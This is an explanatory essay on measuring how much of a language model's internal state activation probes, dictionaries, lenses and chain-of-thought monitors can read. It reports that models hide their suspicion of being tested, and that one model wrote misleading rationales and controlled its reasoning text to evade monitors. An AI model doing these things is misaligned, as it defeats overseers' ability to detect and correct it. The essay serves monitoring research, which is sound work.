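# How Much of a Language Model's Internal State Monitors Can Read

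## What a monitor can look at inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, and much of what they encode never appears in the text. Researchers who want to know whether a model is deceiving its users can therefore examine both the text and these numbers. A *readout* is a procedure that turns the numbers into a label, a set of concepts or a text. A *monitor* is a readout with a decision rule that flags unwanted content while the model runs or while someone tests it.

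No readout recovers all of a language model's internal state. Neuroscientists who decode speech from brain activity have the same difficulty, and they have long reported a decoder's vocabulary (how many items it can tell apart) and its information rate (how much it conveys per unit of time). Both measures can be applied to language models, with some care.

A model may suspect a safety test without saying so. If the suspicion changes its conduct, a good test result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. According to the Substack writer akulakov, Anthropic's readouts of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, showed an unspoken belief that an evaluation was under way in about 29% of test sessions. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript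 and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, meaning that the readouts tied test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The shares for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%. The 43% may include cases where the model also voiced its suspicion, and cheema finds Anthropic's wording on prevalence confusing. Both the 29% and the 43% count only what the readouts found, so they leave out any sessions in which the model suspected a test and the readouts missed it.

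### One token's path through the model

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of several thousand numbers for each one. That list is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector that every later stage of the network reads from and adds to. The network, a transformer, consists of layers stacked in order, often several dozen of them. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms what is already there. In simplified form, the stream x after layer ℓ is

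x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ).

An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. For example, a model with 40 layers and a residual stream 5,000 numbers wide produces 200,000 of these numbers for every token.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix called the unembedding to get one score, or logit, for each token it could write next. It converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

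If a prompt describes a company server with a password file conveniently left in the open, activations somewhere in the model's middle layers may encode "this is probably a test". The next token may still be simply "Sure", which doesn't reveal that information.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this kind. They showed pictures to three models of 7 to 11 billion parameters and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but simple classifiers recovered the object's color, size and material from the residual stream with near-perfect accuracy, and also the number and colors of the other objects in the picture. Only the object's position was harder to recover. The logits held more than the answer but less than the residual stream. The top two, for "Yes" and "No", mainly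 held information that affected the answer, such as noise the researchers had added to the image, but properties of the object that the question hadn't mentioned could be recovered from a longer list of logits. Outsiders can often get such a list, because many commercial interfaces show users the top 20 logits, but none show the residual stream.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses a technique called "recurrent depth", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Such a model runs the same layers over a token several times before it writes anything. Someone with full access can still record the stream at each pass, but has more to read for each word the model writes.

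### Probes, dictionaries, lenses and free-text readers

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict one chosen property from activations. To build one for test awareness, a researcher collects activations from sessions in which the model clearly takes the situation for a test and from sessions in which it does not, then fits a weight for each number in the stream. On a new session, the weighted sum gives a probability that the model takes the situation for a test. Probes need little enough computation to run on every token, but each covers only a property that someone chose in advance. A successful probe also does not show whether the model uses the information. Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that probing measures what is available in the activations, not what causes the output.

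Researchers can build a *sparse dictionary* without first naming the property they want to find. An algorithm, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of directions from unlabeled activations and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each entry is called a *feature* and ideally stands for one concept. For example, one feature might be active whenever the model treats its situation as staged. The method assumes superposition, meaning that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. One feature pushes the number up, the other pushes it down, and both are rarely active. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both features almost perfectly, but any decoder that only scales and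 shifts the number leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Any figure for how much of an activation is readable therefore holds only for a stated kind of decoder.

A *lens* applies the model's own output step to an activation from a middle layer. It multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens that the model would favor if later layers added nothing to the stream. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in 2020. The later tuned lens first applies a learned correction to each layer, which makes the early lists better calibrated. In the running example, "test" or "fake" might rank high at a middle layer and drop out of the list before the final layer. A lens needs little or no training, and researchers have used lenses to recover facts that a model had instructions to keep secret. Because a lens ranks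 single tokens, it is poorly suited to showing a thought such as "the password file is too convenient, so someone is watching what I do with it".

A free-text reader can put such a thought into a sentence. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* project, listed in December 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability publication, trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. One can give an oracle the activations from the password-file session and ask whether the model believes the situation is real. Natural language autoencoders are also free-text readers, but they describe an activation in a passage of text without needing a question. Lenses and free-text readers are both *verbal readers* because their output is words. Fluent output can mislead, since a language model can produce a plausible sentence about an activation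 whether or not the activation supports it.

### Entropy and mutual information

To compare a yes-or-no probe with a paragraph of text, one needs a common unit. Information theory supplies it in the bit. If an outcome i has probability p(i), the entropy of the whole set of outcomes is

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

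*Mutual information* measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable are removed by knowing another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If someone rolls a fair die behind a screen and an assistant correctly calls out "odd" or "even", three faces remain possible. The call reduces the uncertainty from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so it conveys exactly 1 bit. An assistant who reports a hidden fair coin correctly nine times in ten conveys only 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per toss, because the possibility of error leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

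The coin calculation also applies to a probe that detects whether a model suspects it is being tested. In this illustrative example, the probe is right 90% of the time whether or not the model suspects a test. If the model suspects a test in half of its sessions, the probe conveys 0.53 bits per session, as the assistant did about the coin. If the model suspects a test in only 1% of sessions, the entropy of the suspicion is 0.081 bits, which is the most any probe could convey, and this probe conveys about 0.025. A probe that never raised a flag would be right in 99% of these sessions but would convey nothing. Accuracy alone is therefore a bad guide to how much a monitor reads, particularly for the rare states that safety researchers care most about.

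### What brain decoding has in common with this, and what it lacks

In a brain-decoding experiment, researchers record neural activity with implanted electrodes or a scanner while a volunteer tries to speak or looks at pictures, and they train a decoder to recover the words or pictures. They then report the vocabulary size, error rate and speed, which for speech implants is measured in words per minute. Reading a language model is the same kind of problem with two large advantages. First, anyone who runs a model can store every activation, whereas electrodes pick up only a tiny, noisy sample of the brain's neurons. The same input also yields the same activations again, apart from small rounding differences. If a readout misses something that the activations contain, the recording is not at fault. Second, researchers can edit an activation and run the model again from that point. For example,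 they can remove the direction that a test-awareness probe found and see whether the model then behaves differently. No one can do this experiment cleanly on a person, because a brain never returns to exactly the same state. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by the evidence behind them, and put a successful probe near the bottom. Claims at the upper end require an intervention of this kind and a measured change in behavior.

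### Why written reasoning no longer suffices

Until recently, monitors could work with much less. Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought* before they answer, and a second model can read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Mikulik and colleagues (2025) called this a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that it misses some misbehavior and might not last. The warning has held up rather well. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening. AISI defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system.

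OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. OpenAI had Astra perform tasks and asked a monitor model questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had swayed its answer. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the drop is because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, and the gap narrows when the chains are long. In two of the test environments, the gap persists even with long chains. In those two, a change that OpenAI made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of the change.

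OpenAI also found that Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models with its reasoning switched off. It cites AISI evaluations which suggest that Astra's time horizon without reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) measured it on easy math problems that models must answer immediately, though another model, Claude Opus 4.5, estimated the human times. He treats the result as a proxy for opaque reasoning, which he considers a key risk factor for scheming. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without written reasoning than its predecessors.

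Then there is control over the text itself. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the models' lack of such control as reassuring. The test pairs a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, for example to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain keywords. Six months later, OpenAI reported these success rates for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

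| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It filled its chain of thought with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly.

These results have limits. Many come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and in one such test, a sensitive monitor with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning detected nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside innocent-looking text, so the danger lies mostly in misbehavior that takes little reasoning. Noticing a test probably takes little reasoning too. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. A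 monitor of the chain of thought can count those cases, but not the ones in which a model notices the test without writing that it has.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue. They found that a model's ability without written reasoning rises as the base model's perplexity falls (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text), and that some architectural changes raise it too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Developers aim to lower perplexity in the first phase of training, so on this account ordinary progress reduces monitorability as a side effect. The OpenAI researchers concede that ability without written reasoning and control over the chain of thought are both imperfect proxies for monitorability.

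*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. It adds a training stage that rewards chains of thought for high mutual information with the model's output. This restored monitorability in three models after earlier training had reduced it. The method is attractive because it needs no labels and no monitor to train against. However, a chain of thought can be highly informative about the answer and still omit a suspicion that didn't change the answer.

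*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing a move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring by early December 2026. OpenAI names activation monitoring among the alternatives under study, and says it will not let monitoring degrade further beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment generalizes.

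## Choosing the total against which coverage is measured

A developer who switches from monitoring a model's written reasoning to monitoring its activations will want to know what share of the model's internal state the new monitor reads. Measuring that share requires defining what counts as 100%. That quantity is the *reference total*, and *coverage* is the share of it that a readout recovers.

A hypothetical probe that reports at every token, without error, whether the model suspects a test would provide at most one bit per token. That is about 0.00005% of the bits needed to store a mid-sized model's activations for one token, but the probe would cover 100% of a list of safety-relevant contents whose only entry is "suspects a test". Both figures are correct. Related terms are ambiguous too. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities called "capacity", each of which measures a different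 resource.

Five totals are worth considering: stored bits, the variance of the activations, the effect on the model's behavior, the concepts or components someone can name, and a list of safety-relevant contents.

### Stored bits

Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, one token's residual stream, recorded once per layer, takes

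4,096 × 16 × 32 = 2,097,152 bits,

or about 2.1 million. The model then writes one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000. Since log₂ 128,000 is just under 17, that token conveys at most 17 bits. The model stores more than 120,000 times as much as it emits.

This total is easy to compute and needs no judgment about what the numbers mean. It is also the right total for planning storage, since a session of 10,000 tokens would fill about 2.6 gigabytes. But it depends on recording choices that don't change what the model represents. Storing the same numbers at 32 bits doubles it, and recording the stream after the attention part of each layer as well as after the feed-forward part doubles it again.

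There is a deeper problem. Write T for the whole text the model has processed, W for its weights and A for its activations. The model computes A from T and W, so anyone who has both can compute A too. In the notation of entropy,

H(A | T, W) = 0.

The activations therefore add no information to the text and the weights, even about whether the model suspects a test or plans to sabotage its task. Random sampling doesn't change this, because each sampled token becomes part of the text. "Text" here must include hidden instructions, the chain of thought and any pictures, and the equation ignores small rounding differences between computers.

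The same reasoning applies to the 2.1 million bits. For someone who knows the weights but hasn't seen the text, a text of n tokens contains at most 17n bits of information, and the activations computed from it can contain no more. Each additional token therefore fills 2.1 million bits of storage with at most 17 bits of new information, and the rest of that storage holds the same information in other forms. A token usually adds far fewer than 17 bits, because text is fairly predictable.

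Reading activations can still help, because having information is different from being able to use it. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, so in Shannon's sense someone who knows the product has no uncertainty about them, but finding them may take more computing power than anyone has. Similarly, a monitor with the text and the weights has enough information to determine whether the model suspects a test, but it needs a procedure for working that out. In the picture experiment of Fedzechkina and colleagues, the object's color was already in the picture, and the residual stream held it in a form that a simple classifier could pick up.

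The essay *on optimism for interpretability*, from the interpretability start-up Goodfire, similarly argues that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and activations but don't know how to look. A monitor therefore has the bits but lacks usable access to them. The comparison of 2.1 million bits with 17 does not show that 99.999% of the model's thinking is hidden.

The earlier calculation that a probe conveyed 0.53 bits per session still holds, because it applies to an observer who has not already worked out the model's suspicion from the text and weights. An outside auditor who sees only the text, without the weights, cannot recompute the activations, so a recording of the activations would give the auditor new information about how this particular model reacted.

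### Activation variance

One can grade a sparse dictionary by how closely it approximates the activations. If x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation, the *fraction of variance explained* is

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where E is the average over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0. The calculation needs no labels, and it allows a fair comparison of two dictionaries on the same layer and the same text.

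A feature's share of the variance depends on how far it moves the stream and how often it is active, and a dangerous thought may be neither large nor frequent. Suppose a feature for "this is a test" is active on one token in 1,000, independently of everything else in the stream, and when active moves the stream by as much as the stream typically departs from its average. That would be a very large effect for one feature, but the feature would still account for only about 0.1% of the variance. A dictionary could omit it and explain the other 99.9%.

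Share of variance can also understate how useful a monitor is. A good probe reads a single direction, which may account for a tiny share of the variance, yet the probe may detect the one property it targets almost perfectly.

### Effect on behavior

One can instead weigh each part of an activation by what the model does with it. Researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction, let the model carry on from there, and see how much worse it predicts text. They measure this by the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the token that actually comes next. A common score is

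loss recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the normal loss, Lₛ the loss with the substitute and L₀ the loss when the researchers set the activation to zero. This approach has a real advantage over variance, because it gives no credit for reproducing numbers that the model never uses.

However, this score makes the substitute look better than it is. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the substitute raises it to 2.2, and zeroing raises it to 10. The loss recovered is then 97.5%. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into the residual stream at a single layer usually left the model about as good at prediction as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The score is also linear, so a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 counts the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, though the first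 is much worse. In the discussion below the post, the commenter leogao agreed that zeroing is a poor baseline that produces misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the right scaling curve for converting loss into computing power is hard to find. Bushnaq's estimate applies to the dictionaries of 2024, but the score is still calculated the same way.

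A second weakness, more important for safety, is that researchers usually average the loss over ordinary text. Suppose a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes one token in 100,000, and removing the suspicion raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.00005, which nobody would notice, even though that token may be where the model decides whether to open the password file. Effect on behavior is therefore a good total only if it is measured on the kind of behavior the monitor is meant to detect.

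### Nameable concepts and components

Most people who ask how much of a model's state is readable probably want to know how many of the concepts it represents someone can find and name. That number is hard to establish, and nobody knows the total number of concepts to compare it with. As Shi and colleagues note, the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers estimate them with the same methods whose coverage is in question. A dictionary can also split one feature into several entries, which raises the count of named concepts without making more of the state readable.

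Components are easier to count. The feed-forward part of each layer, or MLP, contains thousands of hidden units called *neurons*. A neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them, the gate, through a function that suppresses negative values, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The product is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. Positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions, often in response to different inputs, so researchers at Goodfire treat each sign as a separate *pole*.

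For years, many neurons seemed *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to several unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation. In 2023, Anthropic had a rater score the interpretability of neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries largely because neurons seemed unusable.

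In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project, and in 2019 he and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, from the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, a feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car this way for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, no one has published a second circuit of this kind.

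His positive evidence starts with the same image model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after he retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the small ones covered coarser categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. He attributes most of the remaining cases where a neuron seems to mix unrelated things to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends what it detects during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think it did two unrelated jobs.

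Cammarata gives preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. By his estimate, about nine poles in ten do one main job, though many also respond to a few close variations on it. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers are imprecise. They depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. One neuron's strong activations are about the Titanic, but its weak ones also include other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool found unrelated functions for this neuron too, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata kept an overall score in the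 essay because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he warns against treating it as precise.

The 1.7% from 2023 and the 90% from 2026 come from different models, tools and standards of success, and the first counts neurons while the second counts poles. They therefore don't show that neurons became fifty times more readable. If 90% of poles have one main role, and failures are independent between a neuron's two poles, only 81% of neurons have two such poles, and even those neurons may have a different role for each sign. Better tools and models probably explain part of the increase, but nobody has published a comparison that would show how much.

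### Tests of the claim about neurons

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The first experiment tested how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, it kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

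Next, to find out what each neuron is for, they traced which earlier parts of the network drove it and which later parts used its output, then grouped these circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that far outweighed the others in its effects. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic even on this test. An appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

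Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling random text from passages in which the neuron fires. Another test, which covered only strong activations, had a model use the description to simulate the neuron token by token. The simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

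The 95% is less impressive than it looks because random text is an easy contrast. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages, both those where the neuron fires and those where it doesn't. The neuron will then fire in only about 2% of the passages where the judge expects it to. The 73% is stronger evidence because it depends on when the neuron fires, how strongly it fires, and whether the model relies on it.

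In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) independently tested the 92.2% figure by applying the same budget, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The number rose about sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in Granite. For someone who has to read the neurons, the workload depends on the number rather than the share. If 3% of those 286,000 neurons could not be explained, an assumption that mixes two models, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would be used on every token.

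The same post also notes that Goodfire left one expert untouched, the shared one that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, which is still quite sparse. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by kind. inneratom-ai has not yet checked for this in Goodfire's model, and has announced but not published a test of the 90% claim.

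Other groups also find neurons useful. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) in the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the Gospel writer John. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

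Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

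### How far the percentages conflict

Cammarata's essay also drew criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three replies. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changes the big picture much. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

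Cammarata's figure, that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, and Hilton's, that researchers understand 0.01% of the inner workings, can both be true of the same model. Cammarata counts individual parts, while "inner workings" naturally includes what the parts do together, and there are far more combinations than parts. In a network of 1,000 units, describing every unit but none of the roughly 500,000 pairs would cover 0.2% of the units and pairs combined. With a million units, the figure would be 0.0002%. Hilton may have reasoned quite differently. The example also shows that choosing a large total can easily make a percentage small, so the 0.01% deserves the same scrutiny as the 90%.

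*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives a reason to distinguish a model's parts from its workings. Features communicate through a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are features, so even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would still be in superposition. Some connections would look large but be irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. A researcher could therefore identify every feature correctly and still misjudge which features influence which.

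The Fellows' figure of 1% doesn't confirm the 90% either. It counts moments when a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that contributes one concept in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes could pass this test every time and fail Cammarata's. Passing is still useful for a monitor, because the neuron's activation is readable at that moment if the context shows which concept it is contributing.

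Turner and colleagues describe neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features, whereas Cammarata thinks that description is mostly wrong. Their disagreement is partly substantive, but some of it may be about terminology. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, yet a simple linear readout can separate them perfectly. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence that a layer is hard to read.

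Clean neurons would be weak evidence that the residual stream is easy to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons include the noise that superposition everywhere would cause and the residual stream's greater need for compression. If she is right, we can learn little from Goodfire's findings about how hard it is to read the stream, where most probes, lenses and dictionaries are applied.

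Potts's objection that the claim is a hunch is somewhat weaker now, because he made it before Goodfire published its measurements in November. Those measurements and the Fellows' study make it likely that most neurons can be briefly described by what they do when they fire strongly. The 90% figure is still a preliminary estimate by the person whose thesis it supports. Reading a whole thought is also much harder than describing single neurons. A suspicion that the password file is bait might involve ten neurons, for things such as secrets, staged scenes and convenient coincidences. If each neuron independently has a 90% chance of being clean, the chance that all ten are clean is only 35%. Even if they all were, a monitor would still have to recognize the combination.

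### A list of safety-relevant contents

A safety team usually needs to know only specific things about a model's internal state, such as whether the model suspects a test, intends to deceive, or is hiding a goal. The team can list these contents, produce sessions in which each is known to be present, and count how many its monitors catch. Of the five totals, this list is the only one that directly answers the team's question, and it allows a fair comparison between a probe, a dictionary and a paragraph of text.

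*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows how much the choice of total can matter. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, and used them as detectors without any training. If coverage is measured by counting named components, these neurons score very well and a trained classifier scores almost nothing, because it names no components. But classifiers trained on labeled examples usually detected harmful text better than the neurons did, though the neurons generally outperformed keyword and similarity search. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models, where no one could have supplied labeled examples in advance.

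Nanda's unenthusiastic response to Cammarata fits a preference for practical totals that he had expressed earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain that their team at Google DeepMind had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering toward directly solving problems that matter for safety. For such a team, the share of neurons with a single function is of interest only if it helps with one of those problems.

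The obvious weakness is that people write the list. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to both Goodfire texts that researchers originally wanted interpretability to help them explain and anticipate problematic behavior nobody had foreseen, including in situations outside the training data. No list made in advance can contain such behavior, and a monitor's score on the list does not measure what is missing from it.

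Coverage also depends on how finely the list is divided. Suppose the list has four entries (test awareness, deception, sabotage and hidden goals) and a monitor catches all but hidden goals. Its coverage is 75%. If someone replaces "hidden goals" with six specific goals that the monitor also misses, coverage drops to 33%, though neither the model nor the monitor has changed. If a team counts occurrences instead of entries, a monitor that catches one common kind of content and misses every rare kind may score 99%. It is best to fix the list and the weights before testing, and to publish the result for each entry along with the total.

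The main figure reported for a monitor should be its coverage of a stated list. Coverage measured against the other totals is useful as a secondary figure, as long as each figure is reported with an explanation of what it measures.

| Reference total | Question it answers | Misuse it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Stored bits | How much storage does a full recording take? | Treating the gap between 2.1 million bits and 17 as the amount of hidden thought |
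| Activation variance | How closely does a reconstruction match the recorded numbers? | Presenting 99% of the variance as 99% of the content, though a rare feature may lie in the remaining 1% |
| Effect on behavior | How well does the model work with only the recovered part? | Quoting loss recovered against a zeroed baseline, or inferring from average text that rare decisions are covered |
| Nameable concepts or components | How many units can someone describe well enough to predict them? | Turning "90% of neuron poles have one main job" into "we can read 90% of the model" |
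| Safety-relevant contents | Which of the listed contents do the monitors detect? | Taking a full score as assurance about contents that nobody listed |

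## Measuring a readout's information rate

Two monitors with the same accuracy can convey very different amounts of information. A monitor that is right 90% of the time when choosing among fifty equally likely contents conveys almost nine times as much information per report as one that is right 90% of the time when choosing between two equally likely answers. Designers of brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into text or commands, had the same difficulty comparing their systems. *Brain–Computer Interface Technology* (Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues, 2000) proposed the bit rate as a common measure, which combines the number of choices, the accuracy and the speed.

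### The formula for brain–computer interfaces

Suppose a user wants one of N items and all of them are equally likely. Before the decoder reports anything, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits. The decoder picks the intended item with probability P, and when it errs, it is equally likely to pick any of the other N−1. After a report, the reported item is therefore the intended one with probability P, and each other item has probability (1−P)/(N−1). The uncertainty that remains is

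H(X|Y) = −P log₂ P − (1−P) log₂[(1−P)/(N−1)],

where X is the intended item and Y the reported one. Subtracting this from log₂ N gives the information per selection:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1−P) log₂[(1−P)/(N−1)].

Multiplying B by the number of selections per second gives the rate. With two items and 90% accuracy, B is 0.53 bits, the same as for the assistant who reported a hidden coin. Wolpaw and colleagues used the formula to show that a two-choice system conveys about twice as much information at 90% accuracy as at 80%. The best interfaces of the time conveyed 5 to 25 bits per minute.

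The formula assumes that all items are equally likely, that the decoder is equally accurate on each, and that its errors are spread evenly across the wrong items. Researchers still use it widely. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* calls it the standard equation and applies it to an interface with ten targets, four seconds per selection and no errors, which gives 0.83 bits per second.

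### Rates for speech prostheses

In 2023, researchers in the BrainGate2 clinical trial reported on a woman, called T12, who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Electrodes in her motor cortex recorded activity while she tried to say sentences shown on a screen. Every 80 milliseconds a neural network estimated which speech sound she was attempting, and a language model turned the sounds into words. She averaged 62 words per minute. The system got 9.1% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

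If each word counts as one selection, the small vocabulary gives

B = 5.64 − 0.13 − 0.83 ≈ 4.7 bits per word,

or about 4.85 bits per second. The large one gives

B = 16.93 − 0.30 − 4.52 ≈ 12.1 bits per word,

or 12.5 bits per second. (The word error rate also counts inserted and omitted words, so it only approximates 1−P.)

The second figure is too high for real language. Its log₂ 125,000 term, about 17 bits per word, would be right if T12 chose each word at random from the dictionary. But in English, a few words are very common, and earlier words help predict the next one. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) cites two estimates for English, 1.4 bits per character from text compression and 1.12 from neural networks. Assuming roughly 5.5 characters per word, including the space, each word carries only 6.2 to 7.7 bits. A reader who knows English and has followed the sentence could learn no more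 than that from each word, even with a perfect decoder. At T12's speed, the ceiling is 6.4 to 8.0 bits per second.

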